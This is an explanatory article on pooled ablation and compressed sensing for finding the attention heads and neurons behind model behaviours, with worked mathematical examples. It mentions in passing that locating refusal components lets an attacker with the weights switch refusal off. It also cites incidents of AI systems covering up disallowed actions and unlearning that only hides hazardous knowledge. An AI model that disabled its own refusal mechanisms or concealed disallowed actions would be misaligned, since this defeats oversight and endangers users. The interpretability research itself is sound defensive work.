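# Pooled testing for locating safety-relevant components in language models

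## Components, ablation and the idea of testing in pools

Pooled testing is a method for finding the parts of a language model that drive a particular behaviour. A researcher disables many parts at once, measures the model's behaviour, repeats this with other selections of parts, and uses the combined results to work out which parts matter. The idea goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from US Army draftees and testing each mixture for syphilis, so that one negative result would clear a whole group. Researchers hope for a similar saving in language models, where one trial could clear dozens of parts if only a few matter.

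The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. The field's aims include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking and changing their internal mechanisms to alter their behavior, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Both are much easier when researchers know which components of the model are involved.

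### Attention heads and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Nearly all such models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer adds to these numbers, and after the last layer the model turns the totals into a prediction.

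Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's: it gives every token so far a weight, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens, and multiplies the result by a matrix of its own before adding it to the stream. A neuron works at a single position. It computes one number from the stream there, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector. In the notation of Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, slightly simplified, a stream r entering a layer changes in two steps:

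r′ = r + Σ W_h z_h  (summing over the heads h)

r″ = r′ + Σ a_j w_j  (summing over the neurons j)

Here z_h is the weighted sum that head h collects, W_h is its matrix, a_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j is its fixed vector. Programmers usually write the first step differently, stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two forms are equivalent. Since each component contributes a separate term, an experimenter can remove one term without changing the rest of that sum.

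The size of the search depends on whether one tests heads or neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports pooled experiments on six models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, has 442,368 neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effects of amplifying single neurons.

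Neurons and attention heads may not be the right units to test. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into these components, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Recent work is more favorable to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found them sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which makes it harder to trace a behavior to a few components.

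### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation means replacing a component's output, while the model runs, with a value that carries no information about the input. The simplest value is zero, which Bair and colleagues use throughout their main experiments. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over some set of texts. A head's output on a given input is its average plus a deviation from that average. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes the average as well. If later layers rely on that average, removing it does damage that has little to do with the information the head was carrying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

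Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two harms. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the other components so badly that later computation becomes incoherent. To keep spoofing small, they replace the component with the constant that damages the model least, found by gradient descent. They compared methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should finish with "John". For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. On their account, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component is spoofing.

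The ablation method also changes the order of the components, which matters more for a search. Li and Janson used as their reference the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. Rankings by optimised constant correlated with that reference at 0.907, those by mean ablation at 0.825, and those by zero ablation at only 0.590.

The gap between zero and mean ablation may be narrower for components with large effects. When Bair and colleagues disabled the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that their search had linked to mathematics, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The choice of method therefore seems to matter little for those five heads, but a search that used mean ablation from the start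 might not have picked the same ones.

Programming errors can also make ablation results wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The layer has already mixed its heads by that point, so the slice contains a bit of all of them. To ablate a single head, the code must zero its slice just before the mixing. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects of the faulty and correct ablations were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

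### Scores and what they cost

A behaviour score is a number that summarises what the model does on a fixed set of test prompts. For mathematics, it can be the share of correct answers, and a head's importance is then the intact model's accuracy minus its accuracy with that head ablated. For swearing, Bair and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that invite profanity and counted the swear words in the replies. For refusal, Chu and colleagues used the share of replies to harmful requests that a second model, Llama-Guard, judged safe. A score can also be based on the model's probabilities instead of its replies. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier measure that scores a head by how far ablating it lowers the probability of refusal, averaged over harmful prompts.

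Accuracy can miss the effect of an ablation when it is already near its minimum or maximum. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic questions, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where removing a head might make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer stayed informative in both cases. Pooling makes this problem worse because disabling many components together can push accuracy to its floor, where it can't reflect further damage.

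One evaluation means scoring the model once on the whole test set under one mask, which is the list of components ablated together. The obvious search ablates each head alone and ranks the heads by the damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the number of evaluations this takes as layers times heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1,024 evaluations, or 102,400 worked solutions for a single behaviour on the 100-question sample of GSM8K that Bair and colleagues used. A more careful search removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again, and repeats until it has selected five, which takes about 5,120 evaluations. Testing every neuron in Qwen3-8B once on 100 questions would take 44 million answers.

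Some searches need less computation. Huang's main run on GPT-2 small took under 200 seconds on one Apple processor, because the model is tiny and the score needs no generated text. Safety tests often need much more, because whether a model complies with a harmful request tends to show only in a full reply, which something then has to read.

### What there is to find

Some safety-relevant components may be ones that produce an unwanted output. Researchers have used swearing as a mild stand-in for more serious outputs, and ablating the right heads should stop it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, after incidents that included cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. A short list of responsible components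 would give that work a place to start, and perhaps something to repair.

Another target is hazardous knowledge, usually tested with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that bear on weapons and attacks. The score is accuracy, with 25% expected from guessing. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous material, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Locating the components that hold this knowledge would mainly help auditors check whether it has been removed or only hidden.

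Ablating the components that sustain refusal makes the model less safe, because it starts answering requests it would have refused. Chu and colleagues describe three roles for these components. Harmful-detection heads direct attention to the dangerous word in a prompt, such as "bomb" in a request that would be harmless if the word were "model". Safety neurons strengthen the resulting signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal. A defender can improve safety by amplifying these components. When Chu and colleagues scaled up the ones they had found in six models, the average share of safe replies under an automated jailbreak attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. A defender might also monitor these components for signs that a prompt has suppressed them. An attacker who has the model's weights could use the same list to switch refusal off.

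### Eight components and one culprit

Suppose a model has eight components, and exactly one of them matters for some behaviour. Ablating them one at a time could take seven evaluations, but ablating them in pools takes only three. Mask A disables components 5 to 8, mask B disables 3, 4, 7 and 8, and mask C disables the even-numbered ones. If the score falls under A and C but not under B, component 6 is the one that matters, since no other component is in A and C but not in B. Each component has its own pattern of results. Component 1 is in none of the pools, so it is the one that matters if the score never falls. This design is nonadaptive because the experimenter fixes all the pools in advance. An adaptive search, which halves the list of candidates after each result, would also need three evaluations.

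Now let component 3 matter as well, but less. The table adds a fourth mask, D, for the odd-numbered components.

| Mask | Components ablated | Fall in score if only 6 matters | Fall in score if 6 and 3 both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 10 |

Group testing, Dorfman's approach, treats each result in the last column as a yes or a no. All four pools are then a "yes", which nine different pairs of components could explain. Someone who had run only the first three masks and assumed that a single component was responsible would have picked component 8, which has no effect. Sparse recovery instead treats each result as a number, the sum of the effects in the pool. Only one explanation involving at most two components then fits the four results: component 6 has an effect of 30, and component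 3 has an effect of 10.

That inference assumes sparsity, meaning that only k of the N components matter, with k much smaller than N. Four measurements cannot determine eight unknown effects in general, and only the assumption that at most two components matter rules out the other solutions. When sparsity holds, the number of evaluations needed should, in theory, grow far more slowly than the number of components.

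The graded reading also needs additivity, meaning that ablating several components together must change the score by the sum of their separate effects. Bair and colleagues assume this only as an approximation, for the few heads that matter, and treat the rest as noise. The residual stream does not guarantee additivity, because it sums vectors, and later layers process the total nonlinearly before the model produces the right answer or refusal being counted. Effects can also go in opposite directions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that ablating a small group of heads in Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step thinking turned off, raised its score on one mathematics competition from 30.0 to 36.6 and lowered it on another from 67.4 to 61.4. A pool that contains one component helping a behaviour and another hindering it may show no change.

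The same four masks can give misleading results when effects are not additive. Suppose components 6 and 8 back each other up, so that ablating either one alone has no effect but ablating both produces a fall of 40 points. The falls across the four masks are then 40, 0, 40 and 0, the same as if component 6 alone were responsible, yet ablating 6 by itself changes nothing. Or suppose they form a chain, as detection heads and refusal heads might, so that ablating either one or both produces a fall of 40 points. The falls are then 40, 40, 40 and 0, the same as if component 8 alone were responsible, so the search misses component 6.

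## What the mathematics of yes-or-no pools guarantees

Group testing records only whether the behaviour survived the mask in each evaluation. A component is positive if ablating it alone breaks the behaviour. The theory assumes that ablating a pool breaks the behaviour exactly when the pool contains at least one positive. The task is to find all k positives among N components in as few evaluations as possible. The worked examples below use the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and k = 5, the number of heads that Bair and colleagues linked to mathematics in that model.

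### Dorfman's two stages

Dorfman's scheme tests equal pools once each, then tests the members of the positive pools one by one. With N items, k of them positive, and pools of m items, the first stage takes N/m tests and the second takes at most km, which happens when every positive lands in a different pool. Larger pools mean fewer tests in the first stage but a higher maximum in the second, and m = √(N/k) minimizes the worst-case total. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) gives that total as 2√(Nk) tests.

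For five heads among 1,024, the formula gives pools of about 14 heads and 143 evaluations. An experimenter could test 64 pools of 16 heads, half a layer each, and then run at most 80 individual tests, for a total of at most 144. With a well-chosen pool size, the average is about 141, because two of the five heads sometimes share a pool. Ablating every head separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Other schemes need far fewer evaluations than Dorfman's, but his needs only two rounds and no decoding, and laboratories used it more than any other pooling method during the Covid-19 pandemic.

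### The counting bound

No scheme can go below a certain number of tests, and the proof only requires counting. T tests with two possible outcomes each can produce at most 2^T different strings of results. The number of possible sets of k positives is "N choose k", written C(N, k). If two of those sets would produce the same string, the experimenter can't tell them apart. Certainty therefore requires

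2^T ≥ C(N, k), or T ≥ log₂ C(N, k).

For the running example,

C(1024, 5) = (1024 × 1023 × 1022 × 1021 × 1020) / 120 ≈ 9.29 × 10¹²,

and the base-2 logarithm of that is 43.08. Finding the five heads takes about 43 bits of information, so at least 44 evaluations.

Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013) proved in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* that an experimenter who stops early, after T evaluations, has at most a 2^T / C(N, k) chance of correctly naming all k relevant heads among N. T yes-or-no results can form at most 2^T different strings, and the experimenter can name only one set for each string, so the answer can be right for at most 2^T of the possible sets. The chance of naming all five heads correctly is at most 12% with 40 evaluations and at most about 1 in 8,700 with 30.

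The bound grows slowly with the number of components. Finding five positives would need 44 tests among the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and only 87 among the neurons of Qwen3-8B, though there are 432 times as many of them. The bound grows much faster with the number of positives, and finding 50 among the same 1,024 heads would need about 284 tests. Whether pooling is promising therefore depends far more on how many components matter than on how large the model is.

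### Binary splitting

An adaptive search can come close to the bound by repeated halving. It finds one positive like this:

1. Ablate all the candidates together. If the behaviour survives, none of them is positive and the search is over.
2. If the behaviour breaks, ablate only half of them.
3. If it breaks again, continue with that half. If it survives, clear that half for good and continue with the other one, which must contain a positive even though nobody has tested it.
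4. Keep halving until one candidate remains. That candidate is positive.

Halving 1,024 heads ten times leaves one, so finding a positive takes ten evaluations once a first check has shown that the list contains one. The experimenter then takes that head off the list, leaves it switched on, and starts again. Five rounds take at most 50 evaluations if the experimenter knows there are five positives. Otherwise, the experimenter has to check whether any positives remain before each round and after the last, which raises the maximum to 56.

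Some of those evaluations provide very little information. With five positives among 1,024 heads, a pool of 512 contains at least one of them about 97% of the time, so testing it yields only about a fifth of a bit. Hwang's generalized binary splitting starts each round with a smaller pool, chosen so that it comes back negative about half the time. Here the right size is 128. A positive pool of 128 takes one evaluation to detect and seven more to halve down to a single head, so finding all five positives takes 40. Each negative pool rules out up to 128 heads, and eight negative pools are enough to rule out the rest. The total is at most 48 evaluations, four more than the counting bound.

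### Pools fixed in advance

In halving, each mask depends on the previous result. Nonadaptive designs avoid this drawback. The usual design randomly puts each head into each pool with a probability of about 1/k. Much larger pools would nearly all contain a positive, and much smaller ones would clear too few heads each. With five positives, a good probability is 1/6, which gives pools of about 171 heads, and 40% of the pools contain no positive.

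The simplest decoder clears every item that appears in at least one negative pool and marks the rest as positive. In the eight-component example from the previous section, only component 6 matters. Masks B and D leave the score unchanged, which clears components 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, so the decoder marks components 2 and 6 as positive. It never misses a true positive, but it can wrongly mark a component that was never in a negative pool.

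A second rule uses the positive pools too. Mask A contains components 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the negative pools have cleared all of these except 6, so 6 must be positive. Component 2 appears only under mask C, where component 6 already explains the result, so the data don't show whether component 2 is positive. Aldridge and colleagues describe a decoder that marks a component as positive only if the results prove it in this way. It never marks a negative component as positive, though it may miss a positive one. In their simulation with 500 items and ten positives, this decoder clearly outperformed the clearing rule.

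It is easy to work out how many random pools the clearing rule needs. One pool clears a given irrelevant head if the head is in the pool and all five positives are outside it. With p = 1/6, that probability is

p(1 − p)^k = 1/6 × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.067.

The chance that T pools all fail to clear a given irrelevant head is 0.933^T, and there are 1,019 such heads. After 100 pools, about one irrelevant head remains uncleared on average. After 144, the average falls to 0.05, so the rule identifies exactly the right five heads at least 95% of the time. Dorfman's scheme also needs 144 tests in the worst case, but here they all run in a single round. A design that puts every item into about the same number of pools, instead of assigning each item to each pool independently, yields about 31% more information per test.

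Some applications need certainty instead of 95%. A design can be written as a matrix with a row for each pool, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the pool contains the item. The matrix is k-disjunct if, for any k items and any other item, some pool contains the other item and none of the k. Whichever k items are positive, every negative item then appears in at least one negative pool, so the clearing rule always clears it. The number of pools needed for this guarantee grows roughly with the square of k, while random pools with a small chance of error only need to grow in proportion to k. For five positive heads among 1,024, a standard formula gives a disjunct design of about 600 pools. For 34 or more positives, known lower bounds imply that a disjunct design needs as many pools as there are heads.

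### What adaptivity is worth

Information theorists compare schemes by their rate, log₂ C(N, k) / T, which is the average number of bits learned per test. The counting bound limits the rate to 1. In the running example, Dorfman's scheme has a rate of 0.30 and Hwang's 0.90. The capacity is the highest rate any scheme can reach as N grows while its chance of error shrinks to zero.

Baldassini and colleagues proved that adaptive testing has a capacity of 1 whenever positives become a vanishing share of the items. According to Aldridge and colleagues, fixed designs also have a capacity of 1 as long as k grows no faster than N^0.409, although they do much worse than adaptive ones in some related measurement problems. Their capacity declines beyond that point. For 1,024 heads, N^0.409 is about 17, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem applies as N goes to infinity. Adaptivity matters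 much more if the experimenter requires certainty, because fixed designs then have a capacity of zero.

In practice the gap is wider than these capacities suggest, because simple decoders reach rates of about 0.5 to 0.7 at best. But fixed designs can be faster, because their evaluations can run in parallel. If one evaluation takes ten minutes, Hwang's 48 sequential evaluations take eight hours, however many processors are available. A laboratory with enough processors could run 144 fixed masks in ten minutes.

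Two rounds of testing provide most of both benefits. In the example, 61 random pools leave the five positives and, on average, about 15 irrelevant heads uncleared. Testing these roughly 20 heads individually brings the total to about 81 tests, with no errors as long as the pools behave as the theory assumes.

| Scheme, for 5 positives among 1,024 heads | Evaluations | Rounds | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
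| One head at a time | 1,024 | 1 | none |
| Dorfman | up to 144 | 2 | none |
| Repeated halving, k known | up to 50 | up to 50 | none |
| Hwang's splitting | up to 48 | up to 48 | none |
| Random pools with the clearing rule | 144 | 1 | up to 5% |
| Random pools, then single tests | about 81 on average | 2 | none |
| Disjunct design | about 600 | 1 | none |
| Counting bound | at least 44 | any | none |

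The best pool size depends on k, the number of positives, which a researcher studying a new behaviour won't know. With the clearing rule, assuming twice the true k raises the number of pools needed by about 21%, and assuming half raises it by about 36%. A guess that is far off is a more serious problem, and no single fixed design is efficient for every k. An adaptive search can start by estimating k to within a constant factor, which takes very few tests.

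### Noisy answers

Suppose that each result is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others. Baldassini and colleagues treated the unknown set of positives as a message and the tests as a noisy channel that carries it. A search can't extract more information than the best possible code could send through the same channel, so the capacity is at most 1 − h(ρ), where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

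If 5% of results are wrong, each test gives at most 0.71 bits, and the minimum for the running example rises from 43 tests to about 60. If 11% are wrong, each test gives at most half a bit, and the minimum doubles to 86. Failures lose less information when the experimenter can see them. If a tenth of evaluations crash, the capacity is 0.9 bits per test, and rerunning the crashed evaluations is enough to reach it.

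Scarlett (2019), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Capacity-Approaching Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, gives a practical scheme that comes close to this limit in four rounds. It assigns the items to bins at random, finds which bins contain positives, and uses an error-correcting code to identify the single positive in each of those bins. Two more rounds of tests correct the mistakes. At an error rate of 11%, the formula for the number of tests exceeds its lower bound by only about 6% for five positives among 1,024 items. But Scarlett warns that the chance of failure may shrink very slowly as the problem grows, so the formula isn't guaranteed to hold at this size.

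Noise is especially bad for the clearing rule, because a single false negative permanently clears a positive item. The version for noisy tests instead classifies an item as positive if a high enough share of its pools test positive.

Schemes of this kind assume that errors are independent, which isn't guaranteed in ablation experiments. If a model always outputs its most likely next token, running the same mask on the same prompts again gives the same result, right or wrong. To get independent evidence about a head, the experimenter has to change the prompts or the other heads in the pool.

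### When positives are common

Pooling stops paying once enough of the items are positive. Suppose that each component is positive with probability q. Testing one component gives a positive result with probability q. Testing two together gives a negative result with probability (1 − q)². When these two probabilities are equal, the result of the pair is exactly as hard to predict as the result of the single component, so the pair reveals no more. Setting (1 − q)² = q gives

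q = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382.

Aldridge and colleagues report that no adaptive scheme beats testing the components one at a time when the prevalence is about 38.2% or higher, or about 391 positives among 1,024 heads. If the search must succeed even in the worst case, mathematicians have proved that pooling does not help at a prevalence of 36.9% or higher, and they conjecture that the true threshold is one third.

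The savings shrink long before that. With the best starting pool size, a splitting search needs at most 48 evaluations to find five positive heads, about 523 if a tenth of the heads are positive, and about 820 if a fifth are.

Fixed designs face a stricter limit. If the share of positives stays constant as N grows, even at 1%, no fixed design with fewer than N pools can make the chance of error approach zero. This is because an item can be masked, meaning that every pool containing it also contains another positive, so the results are the same whether or not the item is positive. Under these conditions, the chance that some item is masked does not approach zero as N grows. This result applies only to identifying the whole set without a mistake. An experimenter who can tolerate a few wrong labels can still save many tests with fixed pools, particularly when positives are rare. The result also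 has little bearing on finding five heads among 1,024, where 144 random pools usually succeed.

### Applying the rules to ablation

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that a pool is positive exactly when it contains a positive item. This assumption is nearly true for a disease with a good blood test, but it is doubtful for ablation.

The first problem is that a score falls by degrees, so the experimenter has to decide how large a fall counts as broken. Suppose the cut-off is 20 points, and ablating either of two heads lowers the score by 12. Neither head is positive by itself, but a pool containing both is positive if their effects add up. Binary splitting can then give a wrong answer. The full pool breaks the behaviour, but the behaviour survives when the first half, which contains one of the two heads, is ablated. The experimenter infers that the other half contains a positive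 and keeps halving it. The behaviour survives every later test too, and the experimenter labels whichever head is left over as positive without having tested it alone. Testing that head alone would expose the mistake. A cut-off of 10 points would make both heads positive, but it would also raise the number of positives, and random variation would push the score past the cut-off more often. An experimenter can avoid choosing a cut-off by keeping the graded score, which requires different mathematics.

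Another assumption is that removing irrelevant components does no harm, however many share a pool. Aldridge and colleagues call this the "only defects matter" property, and they cite examples where it fails and no scheme achieves a rate above zero. Random pools for the running example contain 171 heads, a sixth of the model. If losing 171 irrelevant heads wrecks the output, nearly every pool is positive and the results contain almost no information. Smaller pools avoid the problem but save far fewer evaluations. With at most 20 heads per pool, including every head just once takes 52 evaluations.

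The theory also assumes monotonicity: if a pool breaks the behaviour, it will still break it when more components are added. This assumption can fail in language models. In Qwen3-8B, for example, ablating some heads raises a score. If such a head shares a pool with a positive one, their effects can cancel. The clearing rule then clears both heads and loses its only firm guarantee, that it never misses a positive.

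### Splitting a simulated fly nervous system

An experiment on a simulated fly shows how adaptive splitting behaves when these assumptions hold only partly. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) used a published 4,604-neuron simulator of the nerve cord circuits that a fly uses for walking. Other researchers had already reduced it to a circuit of 148 neurons that still produced the walking rhythm. The experimenters always kept the neuron that receives the stimulus and the 144 motor neurons whose output they measured, so the search had to find the other three neurons among the remaining 4,459. By the counting bound, that takes at least 34 yes-or-no tests.

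The method removes a large group of neurons and checks whether the rhythm persists. If it does, the whole group can be left out. If it doesn't, the method splits the group and tests the parts. Parts that are safe to remove separately may not be safe to remove together, so the method then tests their combined removal. If that stops the rhythm, the method removes them one at a time.

Five of seven runs of the splitting method, each with a different random seed, reached the published size of 148 neurons in 66 to 97 evaluations. That is two to three times the counting bound and about 2% of the evaluations needed to test each neuron once. The other two runs got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons, with plenty of their 400 evaluations left. A search that removed random bundles of neurons still had 221 left after 400 evaluations.

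The walking circuit suits group testing unusually well. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed any one of the three key neurons from the reduced circuit, the rhythm failed in all 32 fresh simulations, and removing all three did no further damage. Adding 73 other neurons at random made almost no difference. These results are very close to the ideal case, where a pool is positive exactly when it contains at least one of a few critical items.

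Even so, only three of the five successful runs recovered the published set of three neurons. The other two dropped one of those neurons and kept a different one that could partly do the same job. That substitute passed the loose standard used during the search but failed the stricter one used afterwards. A researcher who ran the search once and got a circuit of the right size could easily have reported the wrong neurons.

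The number of tests would grow only as k log N if the outcome were monotone and if every failed removal meant that the bundle contained a necessary neuron. Mahdavi and colleagues state that the outcome is not monotone in their system and that the method therefore "inherits no worst-case bound in general". One of their examples is a pair of neurons that the circuit can lose separately but not together. That example violates the second condition rather than monotonicity, but it undermines the guarantee just as much.

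They also used artificial systems of 12 components to measure how often such interactions forced the method to fall back on removing components one at a time. This never happened when effects were additive or when every important component was individually essential. Combined removals failed 73% of the time when two components could replace each other, and 75% of the time when the behaviour needed a minimum number of components from a group. An experimenter can therefore use the failure rate of combined removals, which takes little work to measure, as a warning that the yes-or-no theory doesn't apply.

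Running tests in parallel also had a drawback. A variant that tested several parts at once and accepted their removals together reached 148 neurons in only one of four runs. The team used a similar parallel version on a model of the fly's complete central nervous system, which had 176,422 neurons, 157,670 of them eligible for removal. It did worse than the random-bundle search at every level of permitted damage. At the strictest level, it could certify only the intact network.

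The comparison was uneven because the splitting method had 250 evaluations and the rival search had 1,200. The counting bound suggests that 250 may never have been enough. The smallest network the rival search found kept 93 neurons beyond the protected inputs and outputs, but its response was much weaker. Identifying one particular set of 93 neurons among 157,670 takes more than 1,100 yes-or-no answers. Many other sets might have worked about as well, which would make the task easier, but nobody knows how many there are.

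## What the mathematics of graded scores guarantees

Yes-or-no testing discards much of what an evaluation measures. With a cut-off of 20 points, a mask that lowers the model's score by 21 points gives the same result as one that lowers it by 60. Compressed sensing, a theory mathematicians and engineers developed in the mid-2000s, uses the scores themselves. Its central result is that a few measurements of summed effects can determine a long list of individual effects if nearly all of them are zero.

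### The linear model

The theory starts from one equation:

y = Φx + ε

For ablation, the symbols mean the following:

- x is the list of N unknown effects. Its entry x_j is the fall in score that head j causes when it is missing.
- Φ (phi) is a table of zeros and ones with M rows and N columns. Each row is a mask, with a 1 for every head that the mask ablates.
- y is the list of M measured falls, one per evaluation.
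- ε (epsilon) is everything that the sum leaves out, such as chance variation in the score and interactions between heads.

Each measured fall in score is therefore the sum of the ablated heads' effects, plus an error. Bair and colleagues use this model with the signs reversed, because their y contains the scores rather than the falls. An important head then has a negative effect, and they fit an extra constant for the intact model's score.

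Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B with 100 masks gives 100 equations in 1,024 unknowns, which are too few to determine which heads matter without assuming that only a few do.

### A small example

Take six components and four masks. Each component is in two masks, and no two components are in the same two.

| Mask | Components ablated | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 40 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 30 |
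| C | 2, 4, 6 | 10 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 | 0 |

There are infinitely many solutions. One gives component 1 an effect of 30 and component 2 an effect of 10. Another gives component 1 an effect of 40, component 5 an effect of −10 and component 6 an effect of 10.

Now suppose that at most two components matter. Masks A, B and C all show a fall, so the pair must cover all three. Neither component can be in D, because one alone would produce a fall there, and two in D would leave one of the other masks uncovered. This leaves components 1, 2 and 4. Any two of them share one mask, and the fall there must equal the sum of the falls in the other two masks. Components 1 and 2 share mask A, and 40 = 30 + 10. The other two pairs fail this test, so the first solution is the only one.

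Checking all 9 trillion sets of five heads among 1,024 would be impractical. Compressed sensing instead looks for the solution with the smallest total effect, ignoring signs, which a computer can find quickly even with thousands of unknowns. That total is 40 for the first solution above and 60 for the second. No solution can have a total below 40, because each component is in two masks, so the four falls add up to twice the sum of the effects, and the effects must sum to 40. The total is exactly 40 only if no effect is negative. The fall of zero under mask D then means components 3, 5 and 6 have no effect, and the other three equations give effects of 30, 10 and 0 for components 1, 2 and 4.

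The same masks can also fail to locate the components. If components 1 and 6 each have an effect of 20, the score falls by 20 under all four masks. The results would be the same if the two components were 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, so no method of analysis can identify the right pair without another mask.

### The guarantee

Compressed sensing guarantees success when Φ keeps different sparse lists apart. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property. It requires, after a suitable rescaling of Φ, that

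(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every list x with at most 2k non-zero entries, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries and δ is well below 1. The number is 2k because the difference between two lists with k effects each has at most 2k non-zero entries. If Φ never shrinks such a difference close to nothing, two different explanations can't produce nearly the same scores. The example violates the condition, since the difference between "1 and 6" and "2 and 5" has four non-zero entries and changes no score.

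Random matrices of several kinds have this property with high probability once M reaches the order of k log(N/k). Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, summarize what follows: without noise the smallest-total solution is exactly right, and with noise its error grows gradually with the noise level. For five heads among 1,024,

k ln(N/k) = 5 × ln(204.8) ≈ 27.

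This is below the 44 evaluations that the counting bound requires for yes-or-no tests, because a graded score can carry more than one bit. But "of the order of" leaves out a constant factor, so 27 is only a guide to how the number of evaluations grows and shouldn't be used for planning.

### The Lasso and matching pursuit

Real scores are noisy, so no sparse list fits them exactly. The Lasso trades fit against size. It chooses the x that minimizes

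(1/2M) ‖y − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the total of the effects ignoring signs, and λ is a penalty that the researcher sets. Every extra point of effect costs the same, so an effect that doesn't improve the fit by at least that much ends up at exactly zero.

The penalty also shrinks the effects it doesn't remove. If each mask ablates a random share p of the heads, and the columns of Φ are roughly uncorrelated, the Lasso reduces every estimate by about λ/(p(1 − p)), which is 51λ when p is 2%. Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and warn that higher values can push all the estimates to zero. With λ at 0.01, the penalty would remove effects smaller than about half a point on a score from 0 to 100, but effects as large as 51 percentage points on a score from 0 to 1.

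Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the list one component at a time:

1. Find the column of Φ that best matches the falls not yet explained.
2. Add that component to the list.
3. Refit the effects of all the components on the list by least squares.
4. Subtract what they explain, and repeat until little remains.

In the six-component example, component 1 matches the falls in score best, because the score falls by 40 and 30 under its two masks. Fitting component 1 alone gives it an effect of 35 and leaves 5, −5, 10 and 0 unexplained under the four masks. Component 2 best matches these remainders. Refitting the two components together gives them effects of 30 and 10 and leaves nothing unexplained.

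### How many measurements the Lasso needs

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, replaced the vague "of the order of" with an exact threshold. It applies to Gaussian designs, in which every entry of Φ is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

M = 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1.

As the problem grows, the probability that the Lasso finds exactly the right components, with the right signs, goes to one above this threshold and to zero below it. The threshold for the running example is 2 × 5 × ln(1019) + 6, or about 75. In Wainwright's simulations with 128 to 512 unknowns, success rates rose steeply near the predicted number. But those simulations all had at least a dozen relevant unknowns, and the theorem holds in the limit as k grows, so it gives no definite guarantee for k = 5.

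The proof needs three further conditions. The first, incoherence, requires that no irrelevant column closely resemble a combination of the relevant ones. In the combination of relevant columns that best fits an irrelevant column, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. An irrelevant head that is in exactly the same masks as a relevant one has a coefficient of 1 and violates the condition.

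The smallest relevant effect must also be large compared with both the penalty λ and the noise that remains after averaging over M measurements. Otherwise the Lasso can't distinguish a weak head from an irrelevant one.

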